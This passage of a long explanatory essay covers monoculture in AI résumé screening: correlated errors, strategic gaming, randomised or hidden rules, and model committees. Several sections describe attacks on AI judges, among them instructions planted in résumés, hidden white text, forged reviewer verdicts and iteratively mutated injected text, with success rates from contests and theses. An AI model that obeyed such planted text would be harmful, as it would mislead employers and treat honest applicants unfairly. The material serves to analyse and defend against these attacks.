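Here θ is the model's ability, d is how easy the question is, a is how sharply the question separates good models from bad ones, and Φ turns the result into a probability. Each answer option gets its own values, so the formula can account for a tempting wrong answer. When tempting wrong answers were accounted for, the correlations between models shrank greatly, and some became slightly negative.

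The adjustment can also hide real similarity. The analyst infers difficulty from which questions the models get wrong, so a blind spot that every model shares looks like a hard question. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* demonstrates this with 40 simple prediction programs that all used the same method. They seemed unrelated when analyzed on their own, but their similarity appeared when the analysis included other types of programs. OpenAI's models on Helm followed the same pattern.

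The paper also proves that a flexible enough account of difficulty can explain away any correlation, so analysts need to decide in advance what kind of agreement they would expect from independent models. On the Hugging Face data, a more detailed analysis found two clusters of models that seemed to reflect who had made them rather than their accuracy or strengths in particular subjects. The paper concludes that there is some real monoculture in the Hugging Face data, but that the Helm data are inconclusive.

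Fortuna and Bertalanič's results are also hard to explain by difficulty alone. A hard question should make errors larger, but it shouldn't make independent models err in the same direction. Their 15 models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. Even with this shared tendency removed, the correlation between two models' average errors on each question was between 0.60 and 0.69. Misleading wording or similar training data could still push every model in the same direction.

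Mistakes in the answer key are another possible cause, since a wrong key makes every correct model look wrong. Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 5.5% of their questions as suspicious, and removing those questions changed the average error by only about 5%. The key mattered more in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), where the average error correlation between models from different laboratories fell from 0.43 to 0.21 under a provisional rescoring. The 0.43 figure came from only 41 questions.

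Question difficulty probably explains much, but not all, of the raw correlation. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, which is hard to reconcile with Zinner's near-zero result. The two studies used different models, questions and adjustments, so neither refutes the other.

The unadjusted figure is the relevant one for an employer that wants a second model to catch the first one's mistakes. If both models misjudge résumés from people who have changed careers, the second model doesn't help, whatever the reason. The adjusted figure helps show whether a different supplier could do better. If those résumés lack the information anyone would need to judge them, another model won't fix the problem, and the 200 human readers would have struggled too.

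### Why shared errors don't prove that exploits transfer

All these correlations come from cases that nobody had altered to fool a particular model. They measure how similarly the models' verdicts differ from the right ones, but whether an exploit works depends on how much a verdict changes when someone alters the submission. Two models can have very similar errors and still react to the same alteration in completely different ways.

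Suppose two models both score graduates of famous universities 10 points too high. Their errors are strongly correlated, but an applicant who went elsewhere can't exploit this bias without lying. Now suppose a hidden list of skills adds 15 points to one model's score and nothing to the other's. The exploit doesn't transfer, and comparing the models on ordinary résumés wouldn't have shown this. Ordinary accuracy tests also didn't show that Qwen2.5-72B was much easier than GPT-4o to fool with near-empty answers.

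Low correlation between models' errors doesn't prove safety either. Zinner also gave models severely conflicting instructions, which made them fail together 4.3 times as often. The test was deliberately harsh, and Zinner doesn't claim such conflicts are common in practice, but a planted instruction in a résumé creates a similar conflict.

Shared errors become shared exploits when they concern something an applicant can change. If both models overrate long summaries, one padded summary will raise both scores. An employer can look for such features by checking what the models' errors have in common, but it still has to edit some résumés to see whether the scores change.

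A direct way to test whether two models make similar errors is to try a set of tricks on one, then try all of them, unchanged, on the other, including the ones that failed. Suppose the tricks that worked on the first model fool the second 60% of the time. If the tricks that failed on the first fool the second 58% of the time, the second model is easy to fool, but an attacker learns almost nothing about which tricks will fool it by testing them on the first. If the tricks that failed on the first fool the second only 5% of the time, the two models share a weakness, and an attacker who can test tricks on one of them can find tricks that will often fool both.

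## Random and hidden rules as a defence against gaming

An exploit helps applicants most when they know which model will judge them. An employer can keep them from knowing this by choosing among several decision rules at random or by keeping its rule secret. Randomness can deter gaming when tricks are hard to carry out and each applicant gets one try. It deters gaming much less when tricks are easy or applicants can try again. Secrecy sometimes makes decisions worse.

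### When gaming pays

Computer scientists call this problem strategic classification, after *Strategic Classification* (2015) by Hardt and colleagues. In the standard model, the decision-maker announces a rule, and applicants then decide whether to pay the cost of gaming it. An applicant whose true features are x submits the version z with the highest value of:

(value of acceptance × chance that the rule accepts z) − cost of changing x into z

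That version is the applicant's best response. Submitting x unchanged costs nothing, so applicants change something only if they expect to gain more than they spend.

A decision-maker who expects gaming can raise the pass mark. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives an example with scores from 1 to 100, where people with a true score of at least 50 are qualified. Acceptance adds 1 to a person's utility and each faked point subtracts 1/3, so nobody fakes more than two points. If the pass mark is 52, people with a true score of 50 or 51 fake the points they need, and people below 50 don't fake any. The rule then accepts all the qualified people and nobody else, but some of the qualified people have to game it to get in.

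Raising the threshold works because qualified candidates start closer to it. If a trick gets weak candidates past any threshold as easily as strong ones, raising it doesn't help, but choosing the rule at random might.

### A coin toss between two rules

Suppose an employer has two rules that are equally accurate on honest résumés. A weak candidate gains 1 from being accepted and gives up 0.6 to fool each rule. If the employer always uses the same rule, fooling it brings a net gain of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. If the employer tosses a coin to choose the rule for each applicant, fooling one rule works half the time, so the average net gain is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1. Fooling both rules brings 1 − 1.2 = −0.2. Weak candidates now do best by not gaming at all.

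If there are k equally likely rules and each needs its own trick at a cost of c, then:

payoff from fooling j rules = j × (1/k − c)

Gaming is therefore worthwhile only if a trick costs less than 1/k. Two rules deter tricks that cost more than half of what acceptance is worth, but adding a line of white text costs almost nothing. If it costs 0.01, the employer would need at least 100 rules with unrelated weaknesses to deter it. Punishment can raise the cost, since a 10% chance of losing something worth 6 is as bad as a certain loss of 0.6.

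The coin toss also fails if a single trick costing 0.6 fools both rules, because gaming then brings a net gain of 0.4 again. Planted instructions could easily fool both, since they worked on many different AI judges.

Free retries also weaken the defence, because a candidate who has spent 0.6 to fool one rule can resubmit the same résumé until that rule comes up. Two tries succeed 75% of the time, for an average net gain of 0.15, and three tries raise the gain to about 0.28.

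Choosing a rule at random makes decisions about honest applicants less consistent. If the two rules disagree on 10% of honest résumés, the coin decides those cases, and two identical résumés get different verdicts 5% of the time. In effect, the employer has deliberately added occasion noise. It could avoid this within a hiring round by drawing one rule for the whole round and hiding the result. Applicants would face the same odds until somebody found out which rule was in use.

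### When a lottery beats every fixed rule

Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, give general conditions for randomness to help. Their theorem compares rules by how many errors they make after applicants have responded to them. It has two conditions:

1. The best fixed rule still makes some errors.
2. At least two rules tie for best, and no best response to one is also a best response to the other.

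Under the theorem's conditions, some lottery over rules makes strictly fewer errors than any fixed rule. The best lottery can never do worse than the best fixed rule, because a lottery can give that rule all of the probability.

The two tied rules each have error rate R when applicants game them as well as they can. If a fair coin decides which rule applies, no single response is the best one against both, so applicants game at least one rule less effectively than they could. That rule's error rate is below R and the other's is at most R, so the average is below R.

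The proof assumes that applicants harm a rule's accuracy most when they respond to it best, which isn't always true. In Braverman and Garg's example, the people who game the pass mark of 52 are all qualified, and the rule would be less accurate if they stopped. Suppose that the only people who can adapt to either of two rules are good candidates whose résumés are in the wrong format, and that adapting takes 0.6 units of effort per rule. If there is one known rule, they adapt and get in. If a fair coin toss picks the rule, they don't adapt, and an uneven lottery still rejects some of them. Both of the theorem's conditions can hold here, but its conclusion is false.

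A fair coin can also be the wrong choice when all the gaming is harmful. If each trick reduces a candidate's payoff by 0.3, fooling one of the two rules gives a net payoff of 0.2 and fooling both gives 0.4, so weak candidates fool both and the coin toss catches none of them. But if the employer uses the first rule 75% of the time, fooling that rule alone gives 0.45. Weak candidates then fool only the first rule, and the second rule catches a quarter of them.

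Geary and Gouk think the conditions are realistic. Most rules make errors, and when several features carry similar information, equally good rules can rely on different features. For example, one rule might score a candidate's work history and another might score a work sample. They also show that learning a good lottery from data takes roughly as many examples as learning a good fixed rule.

Braverman and Garg had already shown that a random rule can be more accurate than any fixed one, though only where the rule measures a single feature. They also counted the effort that qualified people waste on gaming. In their example, the decision-maker could accept a third of people who score 49, two-thirds of those who score 50, and everyone from 51 up. An extra point raises the chance of acceptance by at most 1/3 and takes 1/3 of a unit of effort to gain, so nobody games. With one person at each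 score, this rule makes two-thirds of a mistake on average. The pass mark of 52 makes none, but the two qualified people who game it use 1 unit of effort between them, so the lottery is better when both mistakes and wasted effort are counted.

Such a lottery is hard to maintain. Once everyone submits their true score, the decision-maker can get perfect accuracy by dropping the lottery and accepting everyone with at least 50, but future applicants will then start gaming again. Braverman and Garg prove that every random rule that is more accurate than all fixed rules gives the decision-maker this kind of incentive to abandon it. The lottery is also less effective when many employers run it independently, because someone who scores 49 and applies to 20 of them has a 99.97% chance of at least one acceptance.

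They suggest giving decision-makers noisier information instead, because it is easier to restrict what an institution sees than to make it keep running a lottery.

### Rewarding real improvement

In all these models, applicants can only pretend to be better. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) also lets them improve. In its example, a teacher grades students on a test and on homework. A unit of effort spent studying adds 2 points to both scores. A unit spent cheating on the test adds 3 points to the test score alone, and a unit spent copying homework answers from the internet adds 3 points to the homework score alone.

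| Where the effort goes | Grade if only the test counts | Grade if only homework counts | Grade if both count equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studying | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Cheating on the test | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Copying homework | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |

Studying wins when both count, and in this example any weight on the test between one-third and two-thirds works. If cheating and copying added 5 points each, no weighting would work, because one of them would always earn at least 2.5 points, more than studying would. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if any rule that rewards better results can get students to study, a weighted sum can too. Finding a suitable rule may be harder when some features affect others, a case that *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) examines.

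The teacher could instead toss a coin after students hand in their work to decide whether the test or the homework counts. Cheating would then earn 1.5 points on average and studying 2, the same as when both count equally. But counting both equally gives students the same incentive to study without making their grades depend on luck. Choosing at random makes more sense when measuring everything for everyone is too expensive.

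Separate evaluators don't necessarily have the same effect, because applicants can choose which one to game. Suppose one employer looks only at the test and another only at the homework. A student who cheats on the test beats an honest one 3 points to 2 at the first employer, and can ignore the second if they need only one job.

Hedden and Raghavan give a similar example in which half of all colleges accept only the SAT and half only the ACT, two American admissions tests. A student can prepare for one test and apply only to the colleges that take it. So a variety of evaluators discourages gaming only if applicants can't choose among them, and picking the evaluator by coin toss after they apply prevents them from choosing.

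### Keeping the rule secret

Organisations, especially in credit scoring, often keep their rules secret to prevent gaming. Kleinberg and Raghavan object that people can work out a lot about the rules from the decisions, and that secrecy favours insiders. In Germany, a campaign collected data from volunteers to reconstruct the secret formula of the credit-scoring company SCHUFA.

Partial knowledge can be worse for the decision-maker than full knowledge. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) define the price of opacity as the error rate when a rule is hidden minus the error rate when it is public. They measured it with 20,222 loan applications from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending website, and simulated how applicants would change six features, such as available credit. The lender used a method from *Strategic Classification* that sets a higher bar to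 allow for gaming. Applicants who didn't know the rule had to guess it from other people's results.

Hiding the rule lowered the lender's accuracy by about 9 percentage points when applicants had seen few results, and by about 4 points even when each had seen 4,096 results. Roughly half of the qualified applicants who would have passed a public rule failed the hidden one when they had seen few results.

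In the example with the pass mark of 52, someone with a true score of 50 who guesses that the pass mark is 51 fakes one point and fails, though they are qualified and could have faked a second. In one of the simulated cases, a woman would have got a loan if she had reported her real details, but a misleading sample of her contacts' results led her to change them, and the lender turned her down. Secrecy hurts people with few contacts most, because they have fewer results to learn from.

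The loss arises because the lender hides its rule but sets the bar as if everyone knew it. A lender that could predict applicants' guesses about the rule would set a better bar. Ghalme and colleagues also found cases where secrecy helped, making the "price of opacity" negative.

Revealing part of a rule can be better than revealing all of it. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which applicants' true scores are spread evenly between 0 and 2, and those with at least 1.9 are qualified. The effort of raising a score is proportional to the increase, and acceptance is worth the effort of a one-point increase. The best public pass mark is 2, but everyone with a true score of at least 1 has enough incentive to reach it, so only 55% of decisions are right.

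Now suppose the employer says only that the pass mark is either 1.8 or 2, and applicants think there is a 90% chance that it is 1.8. Going from 1.8 to 2 costs 0.2, and they think this raises their chance of acceptance by only 0.1, so weak applicants stop at 1.8. Qualified applicants need to add at most 0.1 to reach 2, so they do. Because the real pass mark is 2, the employer accepts every qualified applicant and rejects every weak one.

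The employer has told the truth, but the result depends on applicants holding a badly mistaken belief. After one round of results, they would probably learn that 1.8 isn't enough. If the employer made the belief true by using 1.8 nine times out of ten, it would accept most of the weak applicants who stop at 1.8. A lottery between rules is more robust because it can work even when applicants know the exact odds.

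Hiding a rule that keeps changing can also lead the decision-maker to make more mistakes. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) models applicants who can't see the current rule and respond to a weighted average of past ones, where each rule counts γ times as much as the one that replaced it. In some of the worst cases, hiding the current rule multiplies the decision-maker's mistakes by about 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ is 0.9.

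Hiding which rule a lottery picked can lead a decision-maker to make more mistakes. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (Hutton, Melrod and Shao, 2026) studies a decision-maker who learns a rule while judging applicants one at a time. It cites an earlier result that if applicants don't see which rule the lottery picked, the decision-maker's extra mistakes, compared with the best fixed rule, can keep growing in proportion to the number of applicants. If applicants do see it, the extra mistakes can grow more slowly.

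This looks like the opposite of the two-rule example, where gaming stopped because applicants didn't know which rule they would face. The difference is that the employer in that example already had two good rules and knew how hard each trick was for applicants. A decision-maker who is still learning sees only the altered features, which are easier to interpret when it knows which rule applicants saw and responded to. Hutton and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case over a long run, random methods can't get below the lower limit on mistakes already known for fixed methods.

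### Random defences against repeated attempts

The most direct tests of random defences come from image recognition, where attackers make tiny changes to a picture so that a program misclassifies it. In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020), Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues proved that for any fixed classifier, some random one does better under attack. Their random defence classified 55% of attacked images correctly, compared with 42% for a standard method that trains the program on attacked images. The two defences differ in more than randomness, so the gap doesn't show how much randomness contributed.

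In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) made a fairer comparison. They took three defences that add random noise to an image before classifying it, and built a fixed version of each that reuses the same noise every time. They then considered an attacker who submits the same image repeatedly. If a random defence is right 95% of the time, its chance of surviving 20 tries is 0.95^20, or 36%, the same as the chance that 20 independent readers all resist a trick that each resists 95% of the time. Lucas and colleagues call this effect of repetition the "Nag Factor", after children who keep asking until a parent gives in. A fixed defence that stops 95% of attacks still stops the same 95%, however often the attacker repeats each one.

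However, an attack that gets past a fixed defence works every time, while one that gets past the random defence will probably fail on the next try. As with the 20 firms that shared a model, a fixed defence suits an organisation that can't tolerate a single successful attack. A random defence may suit an employer that worries about many candidates using the same trick, as long as each candidate gets only one try.

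In two of the three defences, randomness added little protection against a single attempt. The third, DiffPure, classified 88% of attacked images correctly with fresh noise each time and 67% with the same noise each time. Alternating between two noise patterns gave 83%, and rotating among three did as well as fresh noise. Lucas and colleagues recommend avoiding randomness whenever possible, but a small amount of variation seems to have helped DiffPure.

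*On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) proves that drawing one model at random from a set gives an average error under attack no higher than that of the worst model in the set. Averaging the models' outputs has no such guarantee, and can be worse than using any one of them.

A system can also draw its randomness in advance. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) argues that, in critical decisions, the same input should always get the same label. Its method draws several random settings once and then takes their majority verdict on every case. The number of settings needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible attacks, and the error under attack stays close to that of the original random version. Because the settings stay fixed, resubmitting the same file cannot change the verdict.

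How much retries matter depends on their price. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) describes a prompt-injection contest in which the defences weren't deliberately random, so teams had to keep changing their attacks. Teams that beat a text classifier needed an average of 89 submissions before their first success, and those that beat an AI judge needed 506. At a cent each, 506 attempts would cost a résumé service with private access to the employer's models about $5.

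An employer that chooses between rules at random can stop the simplest retries by assigning each applicant one rule and using it for all of that person's resubmissions. This doesn't stop people from applying under several names, and two honest applicants with the same résumé can still get different results if they are assigned different rules.

### Is a lottery fair?

When a lottery gives different results to two applicants with identical features, it brings back the unfairness that a shared model was supposed to remove. Braverman and Garg note that the law may require identical outcomes for such applicants, and Geary and Gouk accept that existing regulations could limit the use of random rules.

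Jain, Creel and Wilson's case for randomising scarce goods draws on the philosopher John Broome. As Hedden and Raghavan explain, Broome holds that when people have equal claims to something that can't be divided, fairness requires giving them equal chances. If their claims are unequal, he favours a weighted lottery, in which each person's chance is proportional to the strength of their claim. He finds it implausible that someone with only a slightly weaker claim should have no chance.

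Hedden and Raghavan doubt that everyone is entitled to a chance, and reply that he gives no argument for this entitlement beyond its plausibility. One worry is that the same people would win every time if the good always went to whoever had the strongest claim. They answer that when claims depend on need, getting the good once usually weakens a person's claim to it next time. This answer is less helpful for jobs, because people hired on merit gain experience that strengthens their claim to the next job.

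Creel also has an argument for randomness that doesn't depend on Broome. She thinks the people whom every employer rejects could reasonably object to the whole system if an easy alternative, such as each firm randomising some of its decisions, would reduce this exclusion instead of just moving it to other people.

The objection that like cases should be treated alike seems much weaker when the good is scarce. If two identical candidates apply for one job, one of them has to lose, and a lottery at least gives them the same chance. But two identical borrowers could both get loans, and two identical defendants could both get the same sentence, so a lottery would create an unnecessary difference between them. A defendant who gets the harsher of two rules by a coin toss has much the same complaint as one who got the harsher judge by chance.

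A coin toss between rules also differs from the lottery that Broome defends, because it doesn't set people's chances by the strength of their claims. If one of the two rules underrates an honest candidate, the coin toss puts that candidate at a disadvantage in order to deter other people from gaming.

An employer could come closer to Broome's idea by using chance only near the pass mark. For example, it could interview everyone who scores at least 80 and nobody who scores below 60, with the chance of an interview rising evenly from 0 to 100% in between. Candidates with 69 and 71 would then have chances of 45% and 55%, which is reasonable if the scores are accurate only to within a few points. A trick that adds ten points would raise anyone's chance by at most 50 percentage points, whereas with a strict pass mark of 70 it could turn certain rejection into a certain interview. If the trick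 costs 60% of what an interview is worth to a candidate, nobody with a single application would use it under the lottery.

The employer would sometimes interview a candidate who scored 65 while rejecting one who scored 75. It would also need to let an outsider check the draw, since a rejected candidate can't tell an honest lottery from favouritism.

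## Deploying different models on purpose

Choosing among several models at random, or combining their decisions, protects an employer only if the models have different weaknesses. Buying from several suppliers doesn't guarantee this, because models from different companies share many errors. An organisation that wants its models to fail on different cases has to plan for it.

### Training models to fail differently

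In *Monoculture Robust Learning* (November 2026), Lee Cohen, Jon Kleinberg and Omer Reingold consider k firms that each train a model for the same kind of decision. They study how often all k models are wrong about the same person, which matters most to a good applicant who needs only one offer.

Let q be the chance that a model trained on a random sample of data is wrong about a particular person. If the firms train their models on t separate samples, then:

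chance that every model is wrong = qᵗ

If q is 20% and there are five samples, all five models are wrong only 0.03% of the time. The probabilities multiply because an unlucky sample at one firm doesn't affect the samples at the others.

Training several models on the same data sometimes works too, because each run involves new random choices, such as the order of the training examples. Suppose 20% of runs get a certain applicant wrong, whatever the data. Five runs will then all get the applicant wrong 0.03% of the time, as with separate samples. But if 20% of samples are misleading and make every run fail, five runs on one sample will all fail 20% of the time.

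Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold prove a guarantee for training methods that react little to which sample they get. Suppose two runs make the same random choices but use different samples, and their chance of disagreeing about any given person is at most ρ. If q is below one-half, then for at least a share 1 − √ρ of samples:

chance that all k runs are wrong ≤ (2q + √ρ)ᵏ

The proof has three steps.

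1. Each set of random choices has a usual verdict on the person, the one it gives on most samples. If that verdict is wrong, the set errs at least half the time. Since the average error rate is q, at most a share 2q of the sets can have a wrong usual verdict.
2. On all but a share √ρ of samples, at most a share √ρ of the sets depart from their usual verdict.
3. On those samples, one run is wrong with a probability of at most 2q + √ρ. The runs make their random choices independently, so the probabilities multiply.

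A stable method gives more varied models because, when the data hardly affect the verdict, most of the remaining error comes from the random choices, which change with every run.

The guarantee is weaker than it looks because it doesn't cover every sample. With q at 10% and ρ at 1%, five runs are all wrong at most 0.24% of the time for 90% of samples, but they might all fail for the other 10%. By comparison, a single model was wrong only 10% of the time. A smaller ρ would help, but the data required grows roughly with 1/ρ². Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold therefore recommend separate samples unless an organisation needs this kind of stability for another reason.

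If there is only one dataset, the firms can split it, though each model then learns from less data. The paper draws on an earlier result that compares two models trained on separate halves with one model trained on all the data. In the worst case, the two models both err on the same input less often than the single model errs, but only by a logarithmic factor. The result also assumes that some rule of the type being trained makes no mistakes, which is unlikely in hiring.

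### When a group is missing from the data

No amount of retraining supplies information that the data lack. Suppose good applicants with a certain unusual background make up a share p of the population. A sample of N people includes none of them with probability:

(1 − p)ᴺ

If a group makes up one person in 1,000, a random sample of 1,000 people will include none of them 37% of the time. All the models trained on that sample may then reject people in that group, whether there are two models or 200. A sample of about 6,900 people cuts the chance of missing the group to 0.1%. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold prove that in the worst case, reducing the chance that all the models fail together to γ requires data in proportion to log(1/γ).

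Separate models have no advantage here, because the protection comes from the additional data. If five firms each have data on 1,000 people, the chance that all five samples miss the group is 0.7%, the same as for one pooled sample of 5,000. If a single example is enough to learn from, a shared model trained on the pooled data would nearly always accept these applicants at all five firms, while each firm using its own model would still have a 37% chance of rejecting them.

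Real datasets have gaps like this. Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues note in *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) that healthcare algorithms rely disproportionately on data from a few large hospitals in California, Massachusetts and New York. A hospital in rural Montana could buy three such algorithms and find that none had been trained on much data from patients like its own.

Most employers adapt a general-purpose model rather than train one from scratch, which adds another shared source of error. Suppose half of these models lead to no errors about a certain applicant, and the other half lead to errors 40% of the time. If three firms each pick a model at random and adapt it separately, all three misjudge the applicant 0.8% of the time. If they separately adapt the same randomly chosen model, that rises to 3.2%, because half the time they all start from an error-prone one.

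These results apply to people whose details were fixed before the models were trained. An attacker chooses what to submit after training, and can look for a résumé that fools all the models. The formula qᵗ is therefore of little use for analyzing a tested exploit.

### Combining three verdicts

An employer with several models has to decide how to use their verdicts. Suppose an untested trick has a 20% chance of fooling each of three models, and each also rejects 10% of good candidates. If their errors are independent, the results are:

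| Rule | Weak candidate with the trick gets in | Good candidate rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Accept if any model accepts | 48.8% | 0.1% |
| Accept if at least two accept | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| Accept only if all three accept | 0.8% | 27.1% |

With three identical models, every rule gives 20% and 10%, the same as one model alone.

Majority voting is the only rule in the table that improves on a single model in both columns. If a trick fools each model with probability q, majority voting fails with probability 3q²(1 − q) + q³. A committee (several models with a fixed rule for combining their verdicts) also gives identical résumés the same result, apart from the models' own random variation.

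Correlated errors weaken the strictest rule the most. If the three models behave like one model half the time and independently otherwise, the trick gets past a majority vote 15.2% of the time, up from 10.4%, and past a rule of unanimous acceptance 10.4% of the time, up from 0.8%.

Voting can also make decisions worse if the models differ a lot in accuracy. If one model is wrong 5% of the time and two others are wrong 20% of the time, their majority is wrong 5.6% of the time even if their errors are independent, so the employer would do better to use the best model alone.

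In the running example, each trick has a 5% chance of working on a given model, so an attacker who can test 50 tricks has a 92% chance of finding one that works. If the same trick must work on at least two of three independent models, that chance falls to about 30%.

But a résumé can contain more than one trick. An attacker with private access to all three models can try the 50 tricks on each and combine the ones that work. If the tricks don't interfere with each other, the attacker has a 98% chance of beating at least two models, so the majority vote is slightly easier to beat than a single model. Even requiring all three models to accept the résumé fails 79% of the time.

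Conflicting biases are especially useful in a committee because a trick that wins one model's vote can lose another's. In Yang and colleagues' study, for example, some judges overrated special characters and others marked them down. An employer choosing a third model could look for one that penalizes the tricks that work on the first two.

Committee members should also vote without seeing each other's verdicts. *Forged Peer Judgments Mislead Multimodal LLM Judge Panels* (2026) tested AI judges that could consult one another about an image and found that they readily accepted invented verdicts attributed to other judges. A job applicant could similarly plant a glowing assessment from a fictitious reviewer. Separate voting stops one fooled member from misleading the rest, though it doesn't prevent this kind of forgery.

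### How mixed committees did in tests

Maloyan reported in an October 2026 thesis that committees of models from different families resisted manipulation better than single-family committees. Maloyan gave figures only for the mixed committees and wrote that measuring the difference needs a separate study. The mixed committees faced an attack that repeatedly mutated and rephrased planted text and kept the versions that worked best.

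| Judge | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B alone, the most vulnerable model | 73.8% |
| Claude 3 Opus alone, the least vulnerable model | 42.9% |
| Three types of filter combined | 42.1% |
| Committee of three models | 39.4% |
| Committee of five models | 26.8% |
| Committee of seven models | 19.3% |

Most of these figures have a margin of error of six or seven percentage points. Maloyan emphasises the fall from 73.8% to 19.3%, but this compares the largest committee with the weakest single model. An employer could have got most of the benefit of a three-model committee by replacing Gemma with Claude 3 Opus.

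Voting alone can't explain the results for the larger committees. The thesis tested five models separately, and the attack fooled three of them more than half the time. If a committee of five models had those individual rates and independent errors, the attack would fool a majority of them about 66% of the time. The measured rate for five models was 26.8%.

An attack tuned to one model probably transfers only partly to the others, which is Maloyan's hypothesis for why the committees did well. If so, they did well because the attacker was aiming at one member. An attacker who could tune the text against the committee's combined verdict would probably do better. Seven models also need about seven times as much computing as one, but they add little delay because they can run at the same time.

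*Agreement Overstates Evidence* measured ordinary errors and found that they are less correlated in a committee that mixes strong and weak models. Three leading judges (GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) had an average error correlation of 0.56, which made them equivalent to only about 1.4 independent judges. The average correlation between a leading judge and a small open one was just 0.07.

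That variety did not always improve the verdicts. On one set of 400 comparisons, adding five small judges to six leading ones doubled the committee's effective size, from 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. The larger committee's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, but the majority vote of GPT, Claude and Grok alone was right 93.3% of the time. On 300 comparisons about safety, where the leading judges had less of an advantage, the mixed committee did better, 71.3% against 68%. Adding weaker models seems worthwhile only when the stronger ones aren't much better.

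A committee can also give less weight to votes that are likely to be redundant. The same study ranked decisions by a score that discounts agreement between judges with correlated errors. If every pair of judges supporting a decision has the same error correlation, the score is the square root of the equivalent number of independent judges. A decision supported by three independent judges scores 1.7, while one supported by four judges with an error correlation of 0.9 scores only 1.04. An employer could send the lowest-scoring decisions to a person. But the best method depended on the pattern of shared errors. When the researchers used 100 trusted examples to choose a method for each of eight new datasets, they ended up with ordinary majority voting every time.

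The choice of models for the committee can also affect who wins. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four families of open models judge one another's answers. Every family favoured its own answers, by between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points. Changing the panel's composition changed 18.5% of the outcomes compared with a panel balanced between families. Applicants who write their résumés with a language model might benefit in the same way if a related model screens them, and a balanced committee would reduce that advantage.

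A model's general ability is a poor guide to whether it belongs on a committee. In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026), an expensive leading judge praised a programming bug, while a cheaper judge did not. When the researchers asked both models to solve the task themselves, the cheaper one succeeded in all three attempts. The expensive one succeeded in one of three, and its own answers contained a version of the same misconception. This check took twelve calls per judge and cost about 3 to 15 pence, so an employer could easily run a similar one before choosing its models. A check for judging résumés would be harder to design because they have no answer key.

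### Random assignment and human readers

A committee of three models makes 150,000 readings for 50,000 applications. If the employer instead assigns each application to one of the three at random, it pays for only 50,000 readings, and a trick that works on just one model succeeds a third of the time. But random assignment brings back noise, as the coin toss between two rules did. If every pair of models disagrees on 10% of résumés, two identical résumés get different verdicts 6.7% of the time.

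A committee could reduce the number of readings by using the second and third models only for candidates the first one accepts. If it accepts 10%, the total is 60,000 readings. If a candidate then needs approval from at least one of the other two, the trick succeeds 7.2% of the time at the error rates in the voting table, less often than with an ordinary majority. But nobody corrects the first model's mistaken rejections, so the committee rejects good candidates 10.9% of the time.

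The employer could also keep some of its human readers, say 10 of the 200, and give each of them 250 randomly chosen applications a year that the model has also scored. If 2% of applications contain a trick that always fools the model, the readers will see about 50 such applications a year. Each reader has a 5% chance of being fooled by the trick, so they should reject about 47 that the model accepted.

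Those 47 disagreements won't stand out by themselves. If the readers and the model disagree on 20% of ordinary résumés, there will be about 490 others. Someone has to look for what the suspicious cases have in common, such as an odd sentence or a skill that appears in the extracted text but not on the page. The readers also have to give their verdicts before they see the model's, or they may copy its mistakes.

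Human readers would also restore some of the exploration that a single model can suppress. Gradient Institute recommends checking AI systems with different methods, including human review and fixed rules. It also recommends treating it as a possible warning sign when models all agree on an ambiguous case, and warns that diversity may reduce consistency or efficiency.

### What software engineers learned

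*CyberInsecurity*, the 2003 warning about Microsoft's dominance, came from a trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association. According to EDRi, a European digital rights organisation, the report called for governments to intervene. One of its seven authors, Daniel Geer, lost his job at the security company @stake, which said he did not have its approval to release the report.

The computer scientists Ken Birman and Fred Schneider (a different person from Bruce Schneier) reached a more favourable view of monoculture. In 2007 the US Air Force was planning to put nearly identical software on all its new desktop computers. Birman and Schneider held a workshop on the risks, and their report, *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008), distinguishes three kinds of attack:

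- **Configuration attacks** exploit mistakes in how someone has set up a computer. A monoculture helps here, because experts can design one secure set-up and use it everywhere.
- **Technology attacks** exploit flaws in the software itself. A monoculture makes these worse, because every computer has the same flaw.
- **Trust attacks** exploit assumptions about which other computers are safe. Diverse systems can increase this risk, because one compromised computer may give access to the whole network.

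Birman and Schneider thought configuration mistakes were probably the main problem at the time, though they had no data to confirm it. They advised the Air Force to go ahead with the monoculture and add artificial diversity to it, a combination that *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009) calls "a very sensible defense". Windows Vista, for example, added such diversity by placing parts of the operating system at random locations in each computer's memory. An attack that relied on finding something in a particular place would usually crash the program instead of taking control of it.

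The distinction carries over fairly well to AI models. An employer's instructions and filters are its configuration, and they made a large difference in Roy and colleagues' tests of planted instructions. An employer with one model can concentrate on getting one configuration right. No single set of instructions was safest for every judge in Li and colleagues' study, so an employer with three models would probably need three configurations and would have to test each one.

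Artificial diversity is harder to apply to language models than to software. Moving a program around in memory doesn't change what it does for ordinary users, but even a harmless rewording of a language model's instructions can change its verdict on an honest résumé. A failed memory attack also tends to cause a visible crash, while a language model gives an ordinary-looking score whether a trick works or fails. Even in software, the defence worked only with some probability, and a crash is itself a serious failure in a system that has to keep running.

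### Programs that fail together

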